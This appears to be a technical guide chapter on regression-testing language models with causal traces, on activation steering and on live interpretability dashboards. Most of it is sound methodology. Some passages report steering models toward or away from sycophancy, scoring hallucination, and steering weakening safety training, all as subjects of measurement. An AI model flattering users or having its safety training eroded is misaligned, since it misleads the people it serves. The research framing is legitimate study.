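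The trace itself also needs enough numerical precision. *PAHQ* (2025) notes that a common 8-bit format rounds differences below about 0.016 to zero, and automated circuit searches probably use smaller thresholds. A team can simulate the quantised model by rounding its values as the deployed version does, while computing and storing the trace at higher precision.

### Storing a baseline and comparing with it

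1. Freeze the prompts, the counterfactuals and the answer tokens. Store a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents, so that any later edit is obvious.
2. Freeze the metric, the tracing method, the direction of the swaps and the software versions.
3. Trace the current model and store the result for every prompt as well as the averages.
4. Repeat the trace, with the same prompts and with resampled ones, to estimate normal variation.
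5. Set a tolerance before tracing the new version.
6. Trace the new version and compare the results prompt by prompt.
7. Send any failure to a person, along with the affected prompts and the raw logit differences.

Changing the tracing method between model versions would invalidate the comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two fast methods to six tasks and five models, and the rank correlation between the methods' scores averaged only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Switching methods could therefore change the circuit more than switching tasks.

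Repeating a trace on the same weights and prompts changes the result only slightly, because of noise between identical requests. The choice of prompts affects it much more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* computed exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on the name task, and the scores still varied widely from one sentence to the next, so gradient estimates are not the only source of instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, which is a reason to store and compare the results for each template separately.

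Comparing both versions of the model on the same prompts removes much of the variation between prompts. Suppose a head's average effect on the logit difference falls from 1.20 to 1.05 over 400 prompts, and the effects in each version have a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts. If each version is tested on a separate set of 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.5/√400, or about 0.106. The fall of 0.15 is then 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If both versions are tested on the same 400 prompts, the change per prompt might have a standard deviation of only 0.8. The standard error is then 0.04, and the fall is 3.75 standard errors.

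A fall in a head's effect can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Fine-tuning may alter every weight, so with enough prompts almost every head will show a significant change. The tolerance therefore has to set how large a change is acceptable, for example by requiring a head to keep at least 80% of its baseline effect. In the paired example, the 95% interval runs from 81% to 94% of the baseline, so the head passes. Earlier releases that caused no problems are a good guide to how far effects normally move.

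Replacing the baseline after every release can hide a gradual decline. If a head loses 5% of its effect with each release, it always passes an 80% rule, but after ten releases it has only 60% of its original effect. Comparing each version with an older fixed baseline as well as the previous release would reveal the decline.

### Checking that a named component keeps its effect

An assertion is a condition that must hold for a test to pass. The simplest assertion for a causal trace checks one named part, such as "corrupting this head still lowers the logit difference by at least 1". It takes few runs, and a failure points to a specific place. But the test can also fail when the model is unharmed, because a backup head has taken over and reduced the original head's effect. The assertion also can't detect damage elsewhere in the model.

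*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test case by comparing three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with versions that their developers had trained further to follow instructions. The prompts contained a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". The base models' answers followed the false statement in 65–87% of cases, compared with 22–37% for the instruction-tuned models.

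Suppressing five attention heads in the base models lowered these rates by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing the same number of random late-layer heads made almost no difference. The chosen heads also mattered in the tuned models, but their effects were smaller. Pandere and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, since a rate that starts at 22% can't fall by more than 22 points. Two of the three tuned models followed the statement in less than 30% of cases, so an assertion requiring a 30-point fall could never pass for them, even though the same heads were involved. Logit differences have no such floor, so they are a better metric for this assertion.

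### Checking that a stored circuit still reproduces the behaviour

A team can also store a whole circuit, give everything outside it counterfactual values in the new version of the model, and check whether the answers stay the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) scores a circuit by how often it gives the same answers as the full model on unseen prompts, including the full model's mistakes. This score suits testing whether the circuit still explains the model, but it doesn't measure how well the model performs.

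In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model on maths tasks that it initially did badly. Accuracy improved considerably, but circuits with 5% of the model's connections had a faithfulness above 77% both before and after fine-tuning. A circuit check can therefore miss a large change in accuracy, so it has to run alongside an ordinary accuracy test.

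Many circuits also contain parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani disabled the heads and feed-forward layers in one task's circuit and measured the fall in accuracy on that task. With one tracing method, this fall was only 0.7 percentage points larger than the average fall from disabling another task's circuit, and with the other method it was 5.4 points larger. So a failed check on the invoice circuit may mean the model has got worse in general. Testing an unrelated task's circuit at the same time helps show whether it has.

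Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 conference paper, turned the usual claims about circuits into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is disabled, the performance of the remaining parts is unrelated to that of the full model.
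- Minimality: no connection in the circuit is as unimportant as a randomly added one.

They applied these tests to six known circuits. The two in small models that researchers had built to contain them behaved as expected. Of the four that researchers had found in trained models, a copying circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for the name task and for comparing years passed none of the tests. About 20% of the connections in the name circuit, and half of those in the year circuit, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

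The equivalence test is risky as a release check because a circuit passes unless there is strong evidence against it. Shi and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.1, so a circuit fails only if the data show that its chance of outperforming the model lies outside 40–60%. With 20 prompts, a circuit that did better on 16 of them would still pass at the 5% level. They acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss real differences. A release check can instead pass a circuit only if the data show that this chance lies within 40–60%.

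They also compared circuits with random ones, a comparison that suits release testing better. If a stored circuit no longer beats at least 90% of random circuits of the same size, there is little reason to think it still explains the behaviour.

### Checking that component rankings agree

The broadest assertion compares the importance of every component in two versions. In May 2025, Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a way to do this without deciding which connections belong to the circuit. Each connection e gets a score for the average change in a performance measure L when it is disabled:

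c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

Two sets of scores are then compared by Spearman's rank correlation. With n components and dᵢ for the difference between the two ranks of component i, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

If five heads rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the old version and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the new one, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

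Sun used ρ to compare kinds of problem within one model, not successive versions of a model. A model has high circuit stability on a task if ρ is high on average between the task's subtasks. The cutoff for "high" is somewhat arbitrary. For addition problems in Gemma-2-2B, a threshold of 0.4 put all 64 subtasks in one group, but 80% of the eventual groups appeared as the threshold rose from 0.58 to 0.79. A team would have no reason to expect a threshold of 0.6 taken from this work to suit another model or task.

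A model's behavior can also change while the correlation stays high. In Pandere and colleagues' experiments, the head rankings of the base and tuned models correlated at 0.82 to 0.91, while the rate of following false statements fell by 41 to 50 percentage points. Rankings omit effect sizes, so every head's effect could halve without changing ρ.

Comparing only the most important components or connections requires another arbitrary choice, which is how many to include. The same study found that 8 or 9 of the top 10 heads were the same before and after tuning, but only 28 to 38 of the top 50 connections were. The full rankings of connections still agreed fairly well, with correlations of about 0.7, so many of the differences came from connections near the cut-off. Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that connections changed two to three times as much as components during fine-tuning. An assertion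 about connections will therefore fail more often than one about heads.

### What a changed or unchanged circuit means

A different circuit isn't necessarily worse. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting weights. All six were 98.9–99.8% accurate on the name task. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when copied from another prompt, made the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other models needed two.

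With a 95% requirement, the smallest set in one model grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training. Such a jump can happen when the best pair's success rate falls only from 95.1% to 94.9%. A test asserting that "the circuit has two heads" would then fail, although nothing important had changed. It is better to store and compare the success rate itself.

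The gap between the success rate and the required rate also determines how many swaps the team needs. For a fixed set of heads with a true success rate μ, showing that μ exceeds a required rate τ with an error probability of α takes on average at least

ln(1/α) / [μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))]

swaps, if the test is certain to reach a conclusion eventually. With τ = 0.90 and α = 0.05, that is about 180 swaps if μ is 0.95 but about 5,200 if it is 0.91. In He and colleagues' tests of language models and a small recurrent network, the actual number was 3.5 to 19 times this minimum.

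Searching for the best set of heads and testing it on the same prompts makes false claims more likely, because the best set may have scored well by chance. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, He and colleagues found that this procedure still supported it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Testing a circuit stored before the new version existed avoids the problem. If the team searches for a new circuit, it needs to test that circuit on prompts it didn't use in the search.

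An unchanged circuit is reassuring only for prompts like those traced. Sun found that Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on addition could differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the longer number came first, and that the two orders also produced different rankings of connections. A trace that covered only one order could stay the same while the model got worse at the other.

The false statements about athletes show the same problem in behaviour. When Pandere and colleagues put the claim in a coherent passage about Messi's basketball career instead of a single sentence, the tuned models followed it 88–99% of the time. A team that kept only the single-sentence version as its fixed test would have concluded that tuning had made the model much harder to mislead.

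### False alarms

Suppose each run makes 200 independent checks, and each check has a 1% chance of failing when nothing relevant has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

so 87% of runs would raise an alarm for no reason. People would soon stop investigating them. To keep the chance for the whole run at 5%, each check needs a threshold of about 0.05/200 = 0.00025. Dividing by the number of checks in this way is called the Bonferroni correction. Checks on heads in the same model are seldom independent, so false alarms tend to occur together and the true figure is below 87%. The correction still works in that case, but it is stricter than necessary.

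The permutation test for log-probabilities works here too, with the labels "old" and "new" swapped at random within each prompt. With 1,000 permutations, the smallest p-value above 0 is 0.001, so a threshold of 0.00025 requires at least 4,000. With 4,000, a check fails only if no permutation gives an average difference as large as the real one, so 40,000 would be more dependable. The permutations reuse stored results and need no further runs of the model.

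This test checks whether anything has changed, so it suits updates that should not affect the computation, such as a new version of the tracing library. For new weights, the team should compare a confidence interval with the tolerance, at the same strict level.

The stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect. A difference has to reach about 3.7 standard errors instead of 2.6, which takes twice as many prompts for a change of the same size. Another option is to keep the 1% threshold and repeat every failed check on fresh prompts. A false alarm then has to occur twice, which has a probability of 0.0001 per check, or about 2% per run. But a real change detected 90% of the time on one set of prompts is detected only 81% of the time on both.

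Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple formula for the number of prompt pairs needed to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within ε, with an error probability of δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating a recovery to within 0.05 takes 738 pairs at δ = 0.05 and 1,798 at δ = 0.00025. For the formula to apply, recoveries below 0 must be set to 0 and those above 1 set to 1, so the original values are worth storing too.

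The formula assumes that the team chooses n in advance. If the team checks the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 pairs and stops as soon as they look good, the real error rate will be higher than δ. Asiaee recommends intervals that stay valid however often the team checks. The simplest kind is wider, at ±0.095 after 1,000 pairs compared with ±0.043. A version that adapts to the variation in the data needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in his experiments.

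### A testing schedule

Running every check on every change would take too much computation, so a sensible schedule starts with the fastest. The numbers of passes below are for one possible set of tests:

| When | Checks | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Log-probabilities for 100 prompt pairs | 200 forward |
| Every night, if something has changed | Integrated gradients for the tokens of 20 prompts, and attribution patching of all heads on 100 pairs | 1,200 forward, 1,100 backward |
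| Before release | Exact patching of 20 heads, plus the stored circuit and 29 random ones, on 500 pairs | 26,000 forward |

A useful comparison needs at least 29 random circuits. If a stored circuit beat only 90% of random ones, its chance of beating all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%.

A clear shift in the log-probabilities is a reason to run the nightly checks immediately. Gradient estimates can be badly wrong for individual heads, so when a nightly check raises an alarm, the team should test the affected heads with exact patching before drawing conclusions. After a change of inference engine, the team needs to run only the log-probability checks, unless it can trace the model inside the new engine.

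Worse answers on important tasks are a reason to stop a release, whatever the trace looks like. If only the trace has changed, the reviewer can test the model on more varied prompts, especially ones where the old and new mechanisms might give different answers. If the model answers those well, the team can accept the new trace as the baseline and record why. Blocking every release with a changed trace would mostly block harmless changes.

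### Tools, proposals and evidence of use

The research literature appears to contain tools and proposals for this kind of testing, but no documented case of an organisation routinely running causal traces before a release. Developers may do so internally or describe it in their own safety reports.

llm-ripper's *Causal Tracing* page describes a command that disables or alters chosen heads and feed-forward parts and reports the change in the model's loss or in one token's logit. A team could easily run it from an automatic test. However, it replaces activations with zeros, noisy values or averages, and doesn't list matched counterfactuals among its options, so it can put the model in states that never occur in normal use. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines finding a circuit, evaluating it and using it to edit or compress the model, and its intended users include engineers who want to audit a model's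 safety.

There are working examples of automatic checks on a model's ordinary behaviour. *Alteron* (2026) compares successive versions of text classifiers on a fixed, hashed test set. In a pilot with four versions, it made 81 comparisons and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under the tool's rules. It doesn't look inside the models, so the pilot is evidence only for the testing procedure around a causal trace.

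The closest published example with causal experiments is a set of audits by He and colleagues on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the main tests, they registered claims such as "at most two heads are enough" and predicted how many swaps each would take. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each, and 89% of those tests finished within the predicted range. They audited each model once and didn't compare successive releases, but the results suggest that a team could estimate how much computation a trace needs before adding it to a release test.

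## Steering a model by adding a direction

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it generates text, for example to make its replies friendlier or shorter. Patching, by contrast, copies in an activation from another run. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a team can stop it by no longer adding the vector. Steering can also test whether later layers respond to a particular direction in activation space.

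### The operation and its settings

At a chosen layer, the software replaces the residual stream h with

h ← h + αd

where d is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. All later layers then work from the altered vector.

The value of α means little by itself, because the size of h varies enormously between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured its average length on prompts at the layers they steered. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. If d has length 1, an α of 10 is more than a quarter of the length of h in the Llama model but less than 1% in the Qwen model. The relative strength is easier to compare:

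η = ‖αd‖ / (average ‖h‖)

The value of η depends on which tokens the average length of h covers. In the Qwen model, h is shorter in generated text than in the prompt, averaging about 840, so an α of 500 gives an η of 0.60 on the answer and 0.32 on the prompt.

The best layer also differs between models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) scanned every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for seven behaviours. The best layers were 35–52% of the way through three of the models, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. The middle of the network is a reasonable place to start searching.

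Some teams steer every token, including those in the prompt. Raj starts steering where the answer begins, while *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors that act only on the prompt. A steering strength that works for one choice of tokens may be far too high or low for another.

A simplified example shows why strong steering damages text. Suppose "the", "glad" and "joy" have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and each unit of steering adds 0, 1 and 2 to them:

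| Strength | "the" | "glad" | "joy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 2% | 98% |

"Glad" becomes more likely and then less likely, while "joy" eventually replaces every other word, even where the sentence needs "the". *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports the same pattern in real models, but when the researchers steered early layers, the words that replaced the others were less often related to the concept.

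### Three ways to get a direction

The simplest direction is a difference of means. For friendlier emails, a team collects N pairs of replies, one friendly and one curt, to the same messages. It runs each reply through the model, saves the activation at the chosen layer, and computes

d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

If the activations average (3, 1, 5) for the friendly replies and (1, 1, 4) for the curt ones, the difference d is (2, 0, 1). Both replies in a pair answer the same message, so the message's topic mostly cancels out. This version, called contrastive activation addition, takes one forward pass per text.

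Like a linear probe, a steering direction needs to be tested on new examples. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Raj computed the direction from 900 examples, used another 300 to choose the layer, and kept 300 for the final test. Raj used separate benchmark questions to limit the steering strength. Across all 109 settings selected for the seven behaviours, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the examples used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones.

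A sparse autoencoder provides ready-made directions, one for each feature. The team picks a feature and uses its column of the decoder matrix as d. Some researchers set the feature to a fixed value c instead of adding a fixed amount. If its current value is z, this amounts to

h ← h + (c − z)d

With c = 100, a token where the feature is at 30 gets a push of 70, and a token where it is at 0 gets a push of 100. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used this method in *Steering LLMs?*. For each feature, they generated responses to 20 instructions at various strengths, chose the best strength on 15 of the instructions, and scored it on the other 5. They repeated this with different splits.

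The third option is to train d by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Given example responses that show the desired behaviour, training maximises

Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with d added to h)

where yₜ is token t of the example response. A trained vector can pick up anything that makes the examples more likely, including the writer's favourite phrases, so the test prompts should come from a different source. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, trained vectors on responses written mostly by GPT-4o-mini and tested them on instructions from a separate collection. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the strength and another five to score it.

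### A strength sweep

Suppose the company with the invoice checker also uses its model to write payment reminders, and wants them to be friendlier. It has a direction from paired replies and tries several strengths on new messages. At each one, it measures the share of friendly replies, the share of fluent replies, and accuracy on 1,000 unrelated questions about invoice dates. It also tries random directions and a plain instruction, "Write in a friendly tone." The numbers are invented:

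| Relative strength η | Friendly | Fluent | Invoice questions right | Friendly, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 99% | 91% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 99% | 91% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 48% | 98% | 90% | 21% |
| 0.15 | 63% | 96% | 89% | 21% |
| 0.20 | 71% | 88% | 85% | 22% |
| 0.30 | 64% | 52% | 70% | 19% |
| Instruction only | 78% | 99% | 91% | – |

Before the sweep, the company decided that at least 95% of replies must be fluent and that accuracy may fall by no more than 3 percentage points. The average results meet both requirements at every strength up to 0.15.

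Sampling error makes it less certain that a strength of 0.15 stays within the limit. If 35 right answers become wrong at this strength and 15 wrong ones become right, the net fall is 2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.4, which extends past the limit. If 20 answers get worse at 0.10 and 10 get better, the interval ends at 2.1 points. Raj requires the whole interval to stay within the limit, which would restrict the company to 0.10. With 4,000 questions and the same rates, the interval at 0.15 would end at 2.7 points, so that strength would pass.

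To make a random direction of equal size, the company draws a random number for each entry and rescales the vector to the length of αd. One such vector could do unusually well or badly, so it makes sense to try at least 20. If the real direction were no better than the random ones, it would beat all 20 only about 5% of the time. At a strength of 0.10, the real direction gives 48% friendly replies and the random ones give 21%, so disturbing the model doesn't explain the whole effect. But the instruction gives 78% with no measurable damage, so the company has no reason to steer for this purpose.

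Steering can damage a model's output even at low strengths. *Steerable by Design* (2026) steered a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with differences of means. Doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the score for including the concept from 0.50 to 0.82, but lowered the combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times that strength, the combined score was 0.04. The concept score was still rising because the judge found traces of the concept in gibberish, so choosing a strength by that score alone would have led to the worst setting.

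Simple fluency checks can also miss the damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a detector that looked for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row. At one setting, it flagged none of 96 responses, but only 12 had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 before steering. Reading a sample of the responses is a good safeguard.

### AxBench and later comparisons

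In January 2025, Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. An AI judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

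If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, as does incoherent text that repeatedly mentions the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
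| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Plain trained vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

Prompting had the highest average, and its lead over steering grew on the larger model. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept. It did far better than the plain trained vector, so results depend heavily on how the direction is trained.

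The comparison disadvantaged SAEs in one respect, because the concepts were automatically generated labels for SAE features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are often shallow or incomplete. If a label is wrong, steering with its feature can't produce the labelled concept, while a prompt or a newly trained vector still can.

Later work supports this explanation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the texts that activate them. This nearly tripled the SAE scores on Gemma-2-9B. The new scores were the highest of any method that changes activations at layer 31, and about 91% of the highest at layer 20. Even tripled, the original scores would be below 0.6, while prompting scored above 1.07.

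Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features from the same model to tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA result for several subjects but still did worse than prompting. They kept only the features that best matched a tag, so the result applies to concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, and a given concept may not have one. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for production.

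In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting further on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They trained steering to make responses with a concept more likely than responses without it, and did the reverse to suppress a concept. The steering also kept suppressing concepts when users wrote adversarial prompts that defeated a plain instruction.

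In May 2026, *Steer Like the LLM* reported a method that trains steering to imitate the changes a prompt makes to a model's activations. Applied at layer 20, it outperformed prompting on both AxBench models. The gain came from answers that included the concept more reliably, but the smaller model's answers also became noticeably less relevant to the question. In other tests, models followed instructions better with both a prompt and steering than with the prompt alone, though some became less coherent.

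The original finding therefore no longer holds for every steering method, but it still holds for the two that are easiest to set up, differences of means and SAE features. The prompting score seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reproduced it on Gemma-2-9B at 1.079. Most newer comparisons use the same family of small models from 2024, so they don't show whether steering can match prompting on current models, which may follow instructions much better.

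### Variation between prompts

As with patching, an average can hide differences between prompts. If steering raises the probability of the desired answer by 0.2 on 80% of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest, the probability still rises by 0.12 on average. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the vector reduces the behaviour it is meant to increase.

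Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict how reliable steering would be in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose one behaviour has two pairs with differences of (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and another has two pairs with differences of (2, 3) and (2, −3). Both give the same steering vector, (2, 0), but the differences' average cosine similarity to that vector is 0.97 for the first behaviour and 0.55 for the second, so we would expect steering to be less reliable for the second.

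Steering also worked better when the two kinds of example were well separated along the direction. A team can check both properties using its saved activations, before generating any steered text. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

A direction that works on multiple-choice questions may not work in free text. Raj used an AI judge to score sycophancy in written answers from 0 to 4. As expected, the average was lowest with steering against sycophancy (1.35), higher without steering (2.29) and highest with steering towards it (2.77). For hallucination, meaning made-up facts, steering either way raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. These tests used only 24 prompts per behaviour, and nobody compared the judge's scores with human ratings.

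### Side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They used 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and admitting uncertainty, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. For each direction, they found the range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, then had an AI judge score all 67 behaviours across that range.

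Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 pairs for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so most of these effects can't come from disturbing the model in general.

About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or terser, so a change in length and detail is the first side effect to look for. The effects weren't always symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

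Cosine similarity can't predict these opposite effects, because its value for two directions is the same whichever comes first. It and similar measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so the team has to directly measure the behaviours it cares about. Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the intended change is harmless.

Limiting losses on a few benchmarks doesn't protect other abilities. Raj chose settings expected to lower scores by no more than 3 percentage points on each of three tests of knowledge and common sense. On new questions from the same tests, 40 of 55 settings stayed within the limit and still changed the behaviour as intended. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used to choose the settings, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points. With only 64 maths problems, the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases, so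 the average is more informative than the result for any one setting.

### A feature's label and its effect

An SAE feature's label is based on the texts that activate the feature most, so the label describes when the feature is active. Increasing the feature may have an effect that the label doesn't suggest.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active in statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" and steered it while asking the model about its identity:

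| Strength α | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. If the label described the feature's effect, increasing the feature should instead have kept the disclaimers or added more. Only 12 of 96 responses at this setting were free of repetition, so part of the change may have come from steering damaging the model's output.

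A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share using "we" in place of "I" rose from 6% to 100%. The text was as varied as normal, and 89% of the responses had no repeated phrases. A team that tested this feature only for disclaimers would have missed the larger change, from "I" to "we".

Such clean switches may be rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the 50 Qwen features most closely linked to this style of answer and found no other clean switch, partly because the text was often incoherent by the time its style changed.

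A weaker mismatch between labels and effects is much more common, where a direction detects a concept well but steers toward it poorly. AxBench also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. The linear probe's direction was among the best, with an AUC of 0.94, but its steering score was only 0.098. When Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by how well they detected the concept, the detection AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

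In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they asked AI agents to search 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B for the one that best matched a concept. The best agent overall, Kimi K3, chose features that scored 92.9 out of 100 for activating on the right texts but 30.3 for steering. Expert-chosen features scored 98.9 and 57.8. The steering score counted only the improvement over both the unsteered model and a random direction of equal size. A team that plans to steer with a feature should choose it by its measured effect on the output and record that effect alongside the label.

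### What successful steering proves

If adding a direction changes a behaviour on new prompts, and adding random directions of the same size doesn't, we can conclude that the later layers respond to that direction at the tested strengths. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction without steering.

A direction that steers a behaviour may not be the one the model normally uses to represent it. Steering can activate a path that is normally dormant, as subspace patching can. Many directions may also work. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt, and they steered about equally well despite pointing in clearly different directions, so success doesn't identify one of them as the model's own representation. As with editing facts, the layer where steering works best may not be where the model computes the behaviour.

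To test the ordinary computation, a team can first check whether the model ever reaches the steered state by itself. If d has length 1, the dot product h · d shows how far an activation lies along it. Suppose this value is between −4 and 6 in normal text, and steering works only when it is above 30. The experiment then describes a state the model doesn't normally enter. If steering already works within the normal range, the next step is to set the value to what it would be on a matched prompt:

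h ← h + (s − h · d)d

where s is the value of h · d on the matched prompt. If moving from the "curt" value to the "friendly" value makes an ordinary reply friendlier, and the reverse makes it curter, there is much better evidence that the model uses this direction. Patching the whole activation as well would help rule out a dormant path.

Even then, testing one direction at a time can miss what several do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three features from Qwen3-1.7B, including the disclaimer feature, while it answered open questions and wrote things like recipes. At a strength of 500, subtracting any one of them left the recipes intact. When they subtracted all three together at that strength, 7 of 72 responses kept their structure but had meaningless codes in place of content. The same thing happened in 6 of 2,400 responses with random directions that disturbed the activations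 about as much, and in none of the 360 responses with five other sets of three features.

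## Building and running a live dashboard

A live dashboard shows readings of a model's activations while the model generates text, and may let the user steer what comes next. The company that sends payment reminders could use one to see how friendly a reply is as it appears, and to make the rest of it friendlier. The probes and directions are the same as in offline experiments, but the software has to apply them within milliseconds, often for many users at once.

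### From the model to the screen

Five pieces of software connect the model to the user:

1. A hook, which is a small function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer, copies the residual stream at the newest token.
2. A reader turns the copy into a probe score or a list of active SAE features.
3. An aggregator combines the scores of many tokens into one value for the reply or conversation.
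4. The screen shows this value, ideally next to the tokens that produced it.
5. A control sends a direction and a strength back to the server, where another hook adds them to the residual stream.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple system with hooks and a display but no steering. The tool runs a model once on a sentence and draws the most important connections as a graph in the browser. When the user clicks a point in it, the tool applies the logit lens there. Computing only what the user asks for saves a lot of work, but a live display needs a reading for every token.

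Some readings are far too slow for that. The table gives rough numbers of multiplications per token for a model the size of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens:

| Computation for one token | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | 8,192 |
| SAE encoder with 65,536 features at one layer | 540 million |
| Logit lens at one layer | 1 billion |
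| Logit lens at all 80 layers | 84 billion |
| The model's own forward pass | 70 billion |
| Natural language autoencoder, 500-token description | 35 trillion |

A dashboard could run hundreds of probes without a noticeable delay, but applying a logit lens at every layer takes more arithmetic than running the model itself. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) avoid slowing generation by saving the activations as the model runs and applying the lens after the reply is complete. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method took 4 seconds for 100 tokens, compared with 166 seconds for their version of an older tool that reruns the model for each layer. However, the readings arrive too late to help steer that reply.

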